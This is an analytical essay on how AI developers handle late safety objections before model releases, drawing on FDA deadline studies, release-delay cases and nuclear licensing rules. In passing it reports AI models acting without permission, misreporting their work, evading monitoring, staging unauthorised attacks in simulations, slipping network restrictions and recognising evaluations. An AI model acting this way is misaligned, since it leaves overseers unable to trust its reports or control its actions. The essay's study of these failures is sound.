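The delay in publishing the assessment may also have mattered inside Google. People often notice gaps in their evidence when they write down a conclusion. Google may have had a complete internal assessment on launch day and only been slow to edit it for the public. But if the assessment was still unfinished, whoever approved the release did so without seeing the full argument for it.

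Nolan and Kahn note that OpenAI, like Google, was late, publishing the system card for Deep Research, its research tool, weeks after first releasing the tool. Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, an advocacy group, concluded that companies that couldn't keep such basic promises were releasing models too quickly. Some of them may instead have given paperwork a low priority. Either way, a developer could solve the problem by refusing to release a model until its report is ready. This would put more pressure on whoever writes the report, but the person deciding whether to release the model could read it first.

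### When a rival releases first

A competitor's launch usually puts pressure on the schedule. Under OpenAI's framework, it can also change the safety standard.

OpenAI's clause applies when another developer releases a model with High or Critical abilities and without comparable safeguards. If OpenAI can "rigorously confirm" that this has happened, it may adjust the safeguards it requires in that area, which in practice means lowering them. It sets three conditions:

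- OpenAI judges that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
- It publicly acknowledges the change.
- It keeps its own safeguards more protective than the rival's, and shares information to support that claim.

This reasoning concerns *marginal risk*, the harm one more release adds to what is already possible. Suppose a rival publishes the weights of a model that can guide a beginner through making a known pathogen. A terrorist whom ChatGPT refuses can download that model instead. OpenAI's filter then prevents less harm than before, but it blocks innocent questions from biology students just as often.

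That is a fair point about one filter and one rival, but it is weaker when several companies reason the same way. The third condition stops OpenAI from sinking to the level of the least careful developer, but still allows it to settle just above that level. Another company with the same rule could then settle just above OpenAI. Most of the industry would then have moved close to the least careful developer without any company undercutting another.

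The first condition ought to prevent this, since a general drop in safeguards would surely increase the overall risk. But OpenAI itself judges whether the risk would increase, and it would do so just after a rival's launch.

If a tester shows on Monday that the safeguards on a model due out on Friday are too weak, and a competitor releases a similar model on Tuesday with hardly any safeguards, someone will suggest lowering the requirement instead of fixing the safeguards. Rigorously confirming how well another company's model is protected should take more than three days, so an honest reading of OpenAI's clause rules out lowering the requirement before Friday. But OpenAI doesn't specify who has to do the confirming or how long it should take, and a board in a hurry might accept a few successful jailbreaks and a news article as confirmation.

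OpenAI also tells the SAG to consider the "baseline risk" from other companies' models when judging whether safeguards are sufficient for an ordinary release. It is unclear whether the three conditions apply to that judgement. If they don't, a rival's release could make the SAG more lenient without OpenAI having to acknowledge it publicly.

### What happened when drug reviewers got deadlines

Researchers can't measure whether hurried reviews of AI releases lead to more harm, because there have been too few major releases and there is too little agreement on what counts as a failed one. The best measurements come from reviews at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides whether companies may sell new drugs.

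Until 1992 the FDA had no time limit for deciding on drug applications. Patients and drug companies complained that it was too slow, so Congress struck a bargain in which companies would pay fees to fund more reviewers and the FDA would decide on 90% of applications by a deadline. The deadline was six months for the most urgent drugs and 12 months, later cut to 10, for most others. If the agency missed its targets, it risked losing tens of millions of dollars in fees.

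In a study published in the New England Journal of Medicine in March 2008, Daniel Carpenter of Harvard, with Zucker and Avorn, compared drugs that the FDA had approved shortly before a deadline with drugs it had approved at other times. Of the drugs approved near the deadline, 14% later turned out to have a severe safety problem, compared with 3% of the others. A problem counted as severe if the drug left the market or received a "black box" warning, the most serious kind on a US label.

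The FDA objected at once and couldn't reproduce the numbers, according to Fierce Pharma's *On-deadline drug data disputed*. Douglas Throckmorton, a deputy director at the agency's drug centre, also said that the FDA approves the vast majority of new drugs at or just before the deadline. If so, approval near a deadline is normal and doesn't identify which reviews were rushed.

Carpenter published a correction that July. According to KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines*, the new figures were 15% of 88 drugs approved near a deadline and 5% of 226 others. Carpenter admitted missing four or five black box warnings, but said the FDA's records were also missing many.

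The correction cut the gap from nearly fivefold to threefold. The percentages also represent few drugs, about 13 in the first group and 11 in the second, so a handful of missing warnings can change the result a lot. And 88 drugs out of 314 is far from a "vast majority", so Carpenter and Throckmorton either meant different things by "just before" or were using very different data.

A larger study, *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2012), first examined approval times for 1,034 drugs that the FDA approved between 1950 and 2008. After the six-month deadline was introduced, an urgent drug still under review was about eight times as likely to be approved in the sixth month as in the fourth. By the eighth month, the chance had fallen to about a twelfth of its peak, and there was no such peak before the deadlines.

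Carpenter and colleagues examined the safety record of 337 drugs from the deadline years. They adjusted for the disease each drug treats, how new that type of treatment was, and how much experience the company had. For drugs that the FDA approved in the last two months before a deadline, the odds of a later black box warning were 3.27 times as high as for other drugs, and the odds of a safety withdrawal were 6.92 times as high.

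Carpenter and colleagues suspect that the damage from deadlines happens at the end of the review. By then the FDA has usually settled the main question of whether the drug works, but it still has to agree on warnings, doses and plans for managing the risks. A deadline leaves less time for those discussions. The researchers also point out that everyone can see a missed deadline immediately, while the harm from a bad approval is uncertain and may take years to appear.

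The FDA's side did not accept this study either. In *Time Enough for Safety*, Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli argue that the study contained clear data errors and left out obvious alternative explanations. When they corrected for both, the link between deadlines and safety problems was no longer robust or statistically significant. Nardinelli, an FDA economist, had also written the agency's reply in 2008, so both sides had already taken a position on the question.

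Evidence from a different kind of deadline gives Carpenter some support. *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems* (Cohen, Gurun and Li, 2020) found that regulators in the United States, the European Union, Japan, China and South Korea together made 18.64% of their approvals in December, compared with the roughly 8% expected if approvals were spread evenly over the year. Approvals also surge at the ends of months and before big national holidays. No law requires this timing, and the most likely explanation is that people want to finish pending work.

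Drugs approved in these surges led to more reports of hospitalisation, life-threatening reactions and death. Cohen and colleagues checked whether regulators were leaving their hardest cases until December, or whether companies were timing their applications to get an easier review, and found no sign of either. These reports are an imperfect measure, because doctors and patients don't report every bad reaction and popular drugs get more reports. Cohen and colleagues also accept that faster approval could do more good than harm overall if regulators are normally too cautious.

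There is very strong evidence that deadlines make officials bunch their decisions, and decent but disputed evidence that the bunched decisions are worse. How much worse they are is unknown.

### From drugs to AI models

The parts of the FDA comparison about human behavior should apply best to AI. An AI company's staff can also see a missed launch at once, while they may not learn for months that a release was bad. In the last days of an AI review, people also discuss safeguards and conditions of access, much as the FDA discusses warnings and doses.

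In some ways AI reviewers are worse off than FDA reviewers, who don't work for the company that wants to sell the drug. Even a six-month deadline gives FDA reviewers far more time than a week, and the agency could miss one deadline in ten and still meet its target.

AI developers have it easier in other ways. They set their own release dates and can move them without asking Congress. If a model is hosted, its developer can tighten a filter within hours of discovering a problem, whereas a new warning on a drug has to reach thousands of doctors.

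It is reasonable to expect a difference in the same direction for AI models as in Carpenter's corrected study, and to be more suspicious of a sign-off that arrives the night before a launch than of one that arrives two weeks earlier. It would be a mistake, though, to assume that the difference is also threefold. Part of it may arise because reviews of troublesome products are more likely to run up to the deadline, which would be just as good a reason for a board to look again.

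Cohen and colleagues suggest putting some drugs approved in the busiest periods into a "holding tank" for a second review before final approval. An AI developer could easily do the same with any assessment that its staff finish in the last few days before a launch. This provisional hold would be automatic, so a junior tester wouldn't have to request it.

### Putting numbers on the pressure

Most arguments about rushed reviews rely on leaks, because developers rarely have to disclose how long a review took. Two proposals would change that.

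*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) is a standard for how developers should report their tests for chemical and biological dangers. It was written in consultation with 23 experts from government, universities, charities and AI companies. Under one of its criteria, developers should report how long the safety team had to consider the results before the release. A developer meets the minimum by making some statement about this, and gets full credit for a rough figure, such as a number of days or a range of dates.

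McCaslin and colleagues give a sample answer for a hypothetical release. The tests finish on December 23, the team discusses them from January 1 to 15 and sends its recommendation to the leadership, and the model comes out on January 25. The ten days between the recommendation and the release are enough for someone to read the recommendation, disagree and get a reply.

The criterion covers the time for interpreting results, which is easy to forget when everyone is counting days of testing. For example, Rosenbacke and colleagues recount that OpenAI's engineers noticed some unauthorised network traffic from AI agents in May 2026 but didn't understand its wider significance until an audit about two months later, in July.

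The number of days can still mislead readers, since two weeks is a short time if the same five people are also reviewing another model. McCaslin and colleagues have a companion criterion that helps, under which developers describe any notable disagreements about what the results mean. Readers would learn far more from "The team had two weeks, and two members wanted longer" than from either half alone.

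Rosenbacke and colleagues propose publishing two "clocks", one for how long a developer takes to build a system and one for how long people take to check it. They worry that as AI does more of the work of building AI, development could speed up while checking does not. They also want each developer to state its limit in advance, just as stock exchanges set the price fall at which they will suspend trading. They don't ask anyone to slow down, so a single company could start publishing the figures without much disadvantage.

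Building time and checking time both need careful definitions. It isn't obvious when building starts if the new model is an update of an old one, or when checking starts if testers have been working on snapshots all along. A developer could make its checking time look long by counting from the first automated test.

The ratio of build time to review time could also hide the problem. If one model takes 180 days to build and 30 to check, and the next takes 60 to build and 10 to check, the ratio is the same, but reviewers have 20 fewer days. Some checks get faster as AI improves, but others, such as laboratory studies with human volunteers, take about as long as before.

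The most useful figure for late requests is the number of days between the last important result on the release candidate and the go/no-go decision. If a developer recorded it for every release, a tester who had four days this time and fifteen last time could show the board that the review was unusually short. A short review doesn't prove that anything is wrong with the model, but it is a better reason for another week than the general point that more testing might find something.

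## What happened when people asked for delay close to a release?

Few late requests become public, and nearly all the known ones come from OpenAI and Anthropic. In 2024, OpenAI released GPT-4o on schedule although some of its safety staff thought the testing was rushed. In 2025, Anthropic delayed Claude 3.7 Sonnet for most of a week because its safety team was worried about the model.

In several other cases, the company's leaders apparently chose to delay without anyone pressing them. Those cases show what persuades a developer to delay a release, but not what happens when a junior tester asks for a delay.

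### The GPT-4 test in India

OpenAI and Microsoft, its largest investor at the time, had a joint Deployment Safety Board that was supposed to approve major releases. In late 2022, months before GPT-4 was public, Microsoft tested an early version of the model in its Bing search engine with users in India. Microsoft didn't wait for the board's approval, so the board had no chance to ask for more time.

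Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told The New York Times in June 2024 that the board learned of the test after reports that Bing was behaving strangely towards users, and that the board still didn't stop the wider launch. Microsoft first denied that the test had used GPT-4, then confirmed that it had and that the board hadn't reviewed the test beforehand. The Wall Street Journal later reported that OpenAI's independent directors heard about the test only because an employee stopped one of them in a hallway.

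The evidence here is unusually good because Microsoft eventually agreed with its accuser.

### GPT-4o and the one-week test

OpenAI's leadership had set a May 2024 release date for GPT-4o, and the safety team had to complete a new set of tests for catastrophic risks first. Three people familiar with the matter told The Washington Post that members of the team felt pressured to hurry. The team finished in about a week, and one source said, "We basically failed at the process." According to The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly "squeezed" through safety testing for GPT-4 Omni*, which summarises the Post's report, OpenAI had invited staff to a launch party before the tests began.

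OpenAI released the model on time. Its spokeswoman, Lindsey Held, said the company "didn't cut corners on our safety process", though she recognised the launch had been stressful. A member of the preparedness team, which runs these tests, said the team had completed all of them on a compressed schedule, and that this was "just not the best way to do it".

Both sides accept that time was short, and neither says that OpenAI skipped a test. Neither describes anyone asking for more time and being refused. People who feel pressured may never ask, especially after invitations to the launch party have gone out.

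A lawsuit against OpenAI alleges that safety staff demanded more time for red-teaming and that the chief executive, Sam Altman, personally overruled them so that GPT-4o could come out a day before a Google event. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT, filed the suit in California that August. OpenAI has denied responsibility for his death.

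A complaint sets out what the plaintiffs intend to prove, so it is weaker evidence than testimony or an internal email. But the dates are consistent with the complaint, since OpenAI launched GPT-4o on May 13, the day before Google's event began.

It is also unclear how much another week would have helped. The tests that the Post described were about catastrophic risks. More of them would probably not have revealed how the model talks to a suicidal teenager over several months, but wider red-teaming might have. Anyone asking for more time should therefore say how they would use it.

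According to The Decoder, OpenAI postponed GPT-4o's new voice feature to the autumn because safety tests were still running. Postponing a single feature is a sensible compromise when the unfinished tests concern only that feature.

### The update that felt slightly off

OpenAI has admitted to one mistake of this kind, involving an April 2025 update to GPT-4o. The update did well in automated tests and users in a trial seemed to like it, but some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off.

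OpenAI had to decide whether an impression that its numbers didn't support was enough reason to hold the update. It released the update, finishing the rollout on April 25, but started withdrawing it three days later because the model flattered people and agreed with them far too readily. The following week, OpenAI said publicly that it had made the wrong decision.

This account is quite credible because OpenAI was describing its own error. The testers don't seem to have asked for a specific delay, though, and it's easy to sympathise with whoever had to decide, because a company that stopped every release that felt slightly off to somebody would release very little. But OpenAI could have spent two days finding out what the testers had noticed, which would have been less disruptive than withdrawing the update.

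### GPT-5.2

The Wall Street Journal reported in December 2025 that some OpenAI employees had asked to delay GPT-5.2 and that executives had decided to go ahead. Altman had recently declared a "code red" over competition from Google. OpenAI's executives said that the model had been in development for months and that the code red wasn't the reason for its timing.

OpenAI employees reportedly wanted more time to improve GPT-5.2 rather than to check whether it was safe, so without stronger evidence the case shouldn't count as a refused safety request. But it suggests that OpenAI was reluctant to delay a release for any reason that month.

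### Claude 3.7 Sonnet

In February 2025, Anthropic was about to launch Claude 3.7 Sonnet when members of its safety team warned the chief executive, Dario Amodei, that people might be able to use the model to make biological weapons. The warning came while rivals were hurrying to release their own models and Amodei was closing a funding round that valued the company at more than $61 billion.

Amodei told the team to take the time it needed. After almost a week of tests, the team concluded that the model was less powerful than it had feared, and Anthropic released it slightly late.

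Infobae's *El dilema de Anthropic* (2025), which relays a Bloomberg article, also explains the rule behind the worry. Anthropic sorted its models into safety levels:

- An ASL-2 model could give instructions for biological weapons, but not reliably, or not in more detail than an internet search.
- An ASL-3 model could significantly help someone with basic technical knowledge to make or use such a weapon.

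All of Anthropic's released models had been at ASL-2 or below. If Claude 3.7 Sonnet had reached ASL-3, Anthropic would have had to block dangerous answers and protect the model better against theft. If it couldn't do that immediately, its rules required it to weaken the model deliberately or postpone the release.

The safety team was therefore asking a question that a test could answer within days, and the answer would determine what Anthropic had to do next. This is the closest public example to an ideal late request. The worry was mistaken, but nobody could have known that without the tests, and finding out took Anthropic less than a week.

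The story flatters Amodei, who told Bloomberg that the decision was painful, and it seems to rest largely on Anthropic's own account. It would be more convincing if a member of the safety team had confirmed it independently.

Amodei has held back models at other times too. TIME's *Inside Anthropic* reports that in the summer of 2022 he decided to keep testing the first Claude instead of releasing it, and OpenAI launched ChatGPT about three months later. In October 2026, Amodei wrote that Anthropic had its first Mythos-class models in February but kept them from general release until June, when it had stronger safeguards against hacking. *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026) reports that until then, only a small group of partners working on cyber defence could use them. Amodei said Anthropic probably lost much of its lead of several months by waiting.

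Amodei seems to have been cautious from the start in both cases, so they are some evidence of his priorities but little evidence of how he responds to a subordinate who wants to move a date he has already chosen.

### OpenAI's open-weight model

OpenAI twice postponed its first open-weight language model in years. The June 2025 delay had nothing to do with safety. *OpenAI's open model is delayed* (Zeff, 2025) reports that Altman moved the release from early summer to later in the summer because the research team had done something "unexpected and quite amazing".

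On July 11, with the launch planned for the following week, Altman announced a second delay. He wrote that OpenAI needed time to run more safety tests and review high-risk areas, and that he didn't know how long this would take. OpenAI released the model in two sizes on August 5, about three weeks later than planned.

By then, OpenAI's researchers had trained the larger version to be as dangerous as they could make it in biology and hacking, to see what a malicious user might achieve with the weights. The Safety Advisory Group (SAG) reviewed the results and concluded that even this version didn't reach the High threshold.

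Altman announced the delay himself, so the delay and his stated reason are not in doubt. Outsiders don't know whether a tester persuaded him, or why OpenAI still had high-risk areas to review a week before the launch when it had known for months that it couldn't withdraw the weights once they were released.

### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI told Axios on August 7, 2026 that it couldn't rule out that GPT-6 Astra had a Critical level of hacking ability. It hadn't announced a release date for the model. It expanded its tests and paused some internal work on the model. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* reports that, according to a White House official, OpenAI voluntarily told the government about its plans to delay the release.

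A result from OpenAI's own evaluations triggered the slowdown, which the company said its Preparedness Framework required. OpenAI hasn't said publicly who first argued for slowing down.

OpenAI released Astra on September 3, two days after confirming the Critical rating, which calls for stronger safeguards but doesn't rule out a release. It first gave access to a limited set of organisations and promised access to paying customers within days. OpenAI kept the strongest hacking abilities for a small group of trusted testers, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*.

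The question about hacking was settled in the 27 days between the announcement and the release, but another problem remained. OpenAI acknowledged that Astra was harder to monitor in tests of whether it could evade oversight, and called the decline serious. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, also found that Astra was more likely than two earlier OpenAI models to carry out unauthorised attacks in simulations, according to Mint.

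OpenAI had other reasons to be cautious that August. It was still dealing with the Hugging Face breach, and several senior safety staff had recently left. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety non-profit Fathom, argued in Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* that more researchers would leave without a pause. If he is right, the risk of resignations gave staff leverage that no written rule gives them.

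There is good evidence that OpenAI delayed Astra, since the company and a White House official both confirmed it. The length of the delay is less certain, because nobody outside OpenAI knows the release date it originally had in mind.

### GPT-6.1 Astra: delayed or cancelled?

OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in ChatGPT and Codex, its coding tool, as soon as October 2026. On September 28, a day before its annual developer event, it said it would hold the model back. *OpenAI delays new AI model over security concerns* (Beaumont) attributes the decision to concerns that OpenAI's researchers had raised.

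The model had become better at persisting with difficult tasks, but it sometimes carried on without the user's permission. It also used outside tools when this could be unsafe, and gave misleading accounts of what it had and hadn't done. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar".

Journalists disagreed about what had happened. Beaumont, writing for the Associated Press, called it a delay, while TechRadar's *OpenAI pulls new AI model release following widespread security worries* described both a cancelled release and a temporary pause.

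OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026), written when GPT-6.2 Astra came out on November 17. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that OpenAI planned to keep refining the underlying model, so those who called it a delay were partly right. Customers who expected a new Astra in October got one two and a half to seven weeks later, depending on the day OpenAI had planned to release it.

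Some reports confused OpenAI's decision to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra with its pause in training its most capable models. OpenAI had paused that training after one of those models got around its network restrictions on September 20. That was a different model, as Mint notes, so the pause doesn't explain why OpenAI held back Astra.

The extra time seems to have fixed part of the problem. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that the new models took fewer improper actions in simulated office work and otherwise scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests. But in two tests they more often failed to mention obstacles that blocked their work, such as a missing file. Honest reporting to the user was one of the two areas where GPT-6.1 Astra had failed. OpenAI says extra instructions in Codex greatly reduce these omissions.

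The system card also reports that the new Astra showed more signs of knowing when it was being evaluated (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*). A model that recognises a test may behave better during it, so some of the improvement in the test results may not carry over to ordinary use.

Outside experts mostly welcomed the cancellation, but they couldn't check OpenAI's reasoning. In Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*, Fazl Barez of the University of Oxford said that people need a way to find out how companies make these decisions. Andrea Baronchelli of City St George's, University of London, thought OpenAI was right to withhold the model, and added that the published information didn't show how likely it was to cause harm. *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (Jackson, 2026) credits OpenAI but objects that a private company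 seems to have made the decision alone.

### Anthropic's six weeks

On November 30, 2026, Amodei announced a six-week delay, and reporters disagreed about what Anthropic was delaying. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, wrote that Anthropic was postponing the public release of its latest model. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* said the delay applied to training.

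The six-week delay applies to pretraining, the first and longest stage of training. Amodei wrote in his X post about the essay that "we've delayed pretraining of our next model by at least six weeks" (reprinted in Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office*, 2026). Anthropic moved the start of pretraining from November to January. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay and that he would extend it if he wasn't satisfied by January.

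The confusion is understandable because Anthropic had also paused some releases. In a passage that Johnson quotes from the essay, Amodei says the company recently stopped the general release of new frontier models until it could improve its misuse classifiers, which detect dangerous requests. The classifiers "were not yet at the standard" he thought more capable models required. The pause delayed some launches. Anthropic separately limited its staff's use of one frontier model while it strengthened its monitoring. Scripps News also treats the pause on releases and the later start of training as separate steps.

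The pause on releases is much more relevant to late requests than the six weeks that made headlines. Anthropic had launches planned, found that a safeguard fell short, and postponed them. But Amodei doesn't say which models these were, when they were originally due or who raised the problem, so outsiders can learn very little from it.

The training delay differs from a late request because Anthropic decided on it before the model existed and before any customer was waiting for it. Postponing work at that stage disrupts fewer plans. The company used the time to move more than 100 additional employees to safety projects, according to Mathur in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*.

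Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post, points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see the day training starts. It also found that Anthropic had already told investors, in its October 26 filing to go public, that it had recently chosen to postpone pretraining by more than a month. That filing is better evidence than the essay, because a company can face legal action for a false statement to investors.

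### What the successful requests had in common

| Case | What people had to go on | What the developer did | Length of delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, May 2024 | Too little time for testing | Released on schedule | None |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February 2025 | A specific worry about biological weapons | Tested further, then released | About a week |
| GPT-4o update, April 2025 | Testers' impression that something was off | Released, then withdrew it | None |
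| Open-weight model, July 2025 | Unreviewed risks in a release nobody could reverse | Tested further, then released | About three weeks |
| GPT-6 Astra, August 2026 | A test result close to the Critical threshold | Added safeguards, then released in stages | Unknown; 27 days from announcement to release |
| GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | Poor results on permission and honesty | Cancelled that version | Two and a half to seven weeks until the next version |

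Developers moved the release date when someone could name a specific danger and a way to check for it. "This model may have reached ASL-3, and we can find out in a week" is hard for a chief executive to dismiss. "We need more time to do this properly" may be just as true, but it doesn't specify what the company would learn by waiting.

A written rule also seems to help people who ask for a delay. Ignoring the warnings about Claude 3.7 Sonnet or GPT-6 Astra could have breached the company's own policy. The testers who disliked the GPT-4o update had no rule like that to cite. OpenAI said afterwards that it would treat problems with a model's behaviour as a reason to block a launch, which would give future testers a stronger position.

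How much OpenAI stood to lose by waiting probably mattered too. When it cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, it was already selling GPT-6 Astra and still had something to launch at its developer event. Webtekno's *OpenAI, GPT-6.2 Astra ve GPT-6.2 Sol Modellerini ChatGPT ve Codex'e Getirdi* reports that OpenAI upgraded Sol, the cheaper model in the family, to GPT-6.1 at the event. If Astra had been the only announcement that day, Jain's team might have had a harder time.

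Anthropic delayed Claude 3.7 Sonnet in the middle of a huge funding round, and OpenAI announced the GPT-6.1 Astra decision on the eve of its biggest developer event. Executives who want to wait can evidently do so even at very inconvenient times, so commercial pressure alone doesn't explain the results.

The main weakness of these successes is that whenever a developer moved a date, its leaders supported the move or announced it themselves. There seems to be no public example of a tester, an external evaluator or OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee forcing an unwilling chief executive to wait. The US government has had more success, for instance with the staged release of GPT-5.6.

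Six cases are too few to separate these explanations. Timing also complicates the comparison, because both of OpenAI's 2026 delays followed the Hugging Face breach, when another accident would have been especially damaging. The GPT-4o team might have got its extra week with the same evidence if it had asked in September 2026.

### Why the public cases are a biased sample

A company that grants a delay can announce it and take credit. When it refuses one, the public usually hears about it only if an employee talks to a journalist or somebody sues, often months later. Suppose a company receives 20 late requests in a year and grants four. If it announces all four delays and employees leak one of the refusals, the public knows of only five requests, and the company seems to grant 80% of requests when it actually grants 20%.

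The public record can also be biased in the other direction, because it can miss requests that were granted. Developers often keep their release dates secret, so when a tester gets an extra week, nobody outside the company can see that the date moved. A company could grant most late requests and still be known mainly for refusing one.

Refusals to delay also come to light more often when something later goes wrong. Few journalists would write about a tester who wanted another week for a model that turned out to be harmless. Requests made only to stall are probably missing from the public record too, since a company gains little from publicising them and the people who made them are unlikely to boast about it. The public cases therefore make late requests look better founded than they typically are.

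Legal agreements can keep refused requests for delay hidden for longer. Until May 2024, OpenAI pressured departing employees to sign agreements not to criticise the company, and those who would not sign risked losing equity they had already earned, as Kelsey Piper reported in Vox. Anyone who lost an argument about a release date before then had a strong financial reason to keep quiet about it.

Companies have reasons to publicise delays. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) describes the aim of his "race to the top" strategy as showing by example that responsible practices are possible, so that rivals feel pressure to copy them. This works only if other people hear about the example. That is a respectable reason to publish, but it means that Anthropic's list of costly decisions isn't a fair sample of its decisions.

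Publicity can also bring commercial benefits. When OpenAI said in 2019 that GPT-2 was too dangerous to release in full, the announcement drew enormous attention. Anthropic's shares rose by nearly 16% on the day Amodei announced the training delay. Tech Trenches notes that index funds had to buy the stock that day, so we can't tell how much of the rise the essay caused. Still, investors didn't treat a six-week delay as a disaster.

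The announced delays were real. Anthropic gave up months of general sales of Mythos, and OpenAI discarded a version of its best model. But the public cases are much better for learning what a persuasive request looks like than for estimating how often late requests succeed. Estimating that would require developers to log every late request when it arrives, including the ones they refuse, and publish the totals.

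## What new evidence should be enough to reopen a completed assessment?

In the known cases, developers moved a release date when someone could name a danger and a way to check for it. A review board also needs a standard for less clear requests. That standard should not let almost any new result reopen a completed assessment, because then the assessment never really ends, but it should require less than proof of danger, because otherwise the board will learn about some dangers after the release.

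AI developers have written little about what new evidence should be enough to reopen a completed assessment. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses reactors, has a much more developed rule, and people have argued over it in court since at least the 1980s.

### The triggers OpenAI already accepts

OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework lists several events that should make the company reassess a model's risks. Most of these events matter only after release.

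| Trigger | When it applies | What OpenAI says it will do |
|---|---|---|
| A condition that OpenAI foresaw when it accepted the risk comes true | Before or after release | Nothing specific, but the recorded justification may no longer hold |
| OpenAI has reasonable grounds to believe that the basis for accepting the risk has been "materially undermined" | Mostly after release, for models under the EU's AI Act | Assess the risk again, then update its report as appropriate |
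| Six months pass | After release, for the most capable models | Decide whether to update the report |
| OpenAI releases an updated model, or has reason to believe a model's risks have materially changed | Mostly after release | Possibly run some lighter tests |

OpenAI gives three examples of what could materially undermine its basis for accepting a risk: further training that changes what the model can do, a new use or integration that makes it riskier, and a serious incident. "Reasonable grounds to believe" is a fairly low standard, well short of proof, but meeting it leads only to a new assessment and perhaps a revised document, and OpenAI sets no deadline for either.

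OpenAI releases new models more often than every six months, so few models will still be among its most capable when their six-month check is due. GPT-6.2 Astra, for example, came out about eleven weeks after GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI also considers an update unnecessary if it plans to release a more capable model within a month.

In the last week before a release, a tester can rely mainly on the conditions OpenAI wrote down when it accepted the risk, plus the fast track to the Safety Advisory Group (SAG). Those conditions help only if they are specific. "The model proves more dangerous than expected" is too vague to settle a dispute about reopening the assessment, but a condition such as "Someone gets exploit code past the filter in more than 1% of attempts" could settle one quickly.

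For some risks there may be no earlier result to contradict. OpenAI thinks monitoring after release is often a better way to deal with harmful manipulation, such as using a model in influence operations, than testing before release. If OpenAI never tested a model for manipulation, a tester who finds a manipulation problem three days before launch has no earlier test result to dispute.

### How the nuclear rule works

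When a company applies for a reactor licence, people whose interests the plant may affect can raise specific objections. A licensing board, which is independent of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's technical staff, hears the objections that meet its standards. After the hearing, the board closes the record, which is the evidence it will use to decide. Anyone who finds new evidence after that has to ask the board to reopen the record.

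The rule is short. According to eCFR's *Motions to reopen* (2004), the US government's online text of the regulation, a request has to meet three criteria:

- It is timely.
- It addresses a significant safety or environmental issue.
- It demonstrates that a "materially different result" would have been likely if the board had considered the evidence at the start.

The person asking to reopen has to explain separately how the request meets each criterion, and support the explanation with sworn statements from experts or people who know the facts. If the evidence comes from a confidential informant, they have to tell the presiding officer who the informant is and ask for a protective order. An AI company could use the same arrangement for a worried employee. One person on the review board would know the employee's name and could ask how they got the result, but the name would be kept from the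 employee's manager.

The rule lets the presiding officer consider an "exceptionally grave issue" even if the request is late. As written, this exception applies only to the lateness, so the evidence must still be likely to change the result.

This exception suits AI well. Suppose a tester finds a way to make the model give instructions for building a biological weapon, forgets to report it for two weeks, and remembers the day before launch. Ignoring the finding would mostly harm people who had nothing to do with the delay.

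If the request raises an issue that nobody had argued about before, it must also meet the rule for late filings, which requires good cause. The NRC's March proposal, *Streamlining Contested Adjudications in Licensing Proceedings* (2026), explains good cause as a timely filing based on new, materially different information. The proposal would give people 30 days from the new information to file, or 20 in the fastest cases. Boards already usually allowed 30 days.

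Lateness is therefore measured from when the information appears, which is sensible. A tester who gets a result on Tuesday and reports it on Wednesday has been prompt, even if the release is on Friday.

A request only for more time falls under a separate rule. In the same proposal, the NRC (2026) complained that it had often granted extensions for ordinary reasons, such as the complexity of a reactor application. It wanted to limit them to extraordinary events outside the requester's control, such as illness or bad weather. If an extension could delay the whole case, the requester would need to show "unavoidable and extreme circumstances". One board found such circumstances after the attacks of September 11, 2001, when security information was suddenly unavailable.

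That rule would be harsh for AI testers, because a new model's complexity is a good reason to need another week with it. But a tester who got the model late could at least say that the cause was outside their control.

### A date after which objections must be stronger

The NRC has since tightened its procedures. National Law Review's *Navigating Nuclear* (2026) reports that the final rule, published on November 3, covers cases announced on or after December 3. For each type of case, the NRC sets a date after which any objection that raises a new issue must meet the standard for reopening.

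According to the March proposal, a date seemed necessary because under the old rules people could keep the record open until the end of the NRC's review by filing one new objection after another, even if none deserved a hearing.

The NRC also proposed a schedule that left time for late objections. If someone filed a strong new objection the day after the board's first decision, the board could generally still hold a second full hearing and finish within the 12 or 18 months allowed for the licence.

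AI developers could copy both ideas. A developer could tell its testers at the start that any new objection after, say, June 10 must pass the materiality test, and plan the launch for June 20. That would leave ten days to investigate one serious problem. If it planned the launch for June 11, it would have to move the date to investigate any late finding.

### How hard the standard is to meet

In March 2011, the owner of the Pilgrim nuclear plant in Massachusetts was waiting for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to renew the plant's licence when an earthquake and tsunami led to meltdowns at Fukushima in Japan. Fukushima's reactors were similar in design to Pilgrim's. Massachusetts asked the NRC to reopen the record and look again at the risk of a severe accident, including a fire in the pool that holds used fuel.

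The licensing board refused, and the NRC's commissioners agreed. They found the state hadn't shown that the new evidence would probably have changed the result. The NRC renewed the licence in 2012, and a federal appeals court upheld the refusal in 2013.

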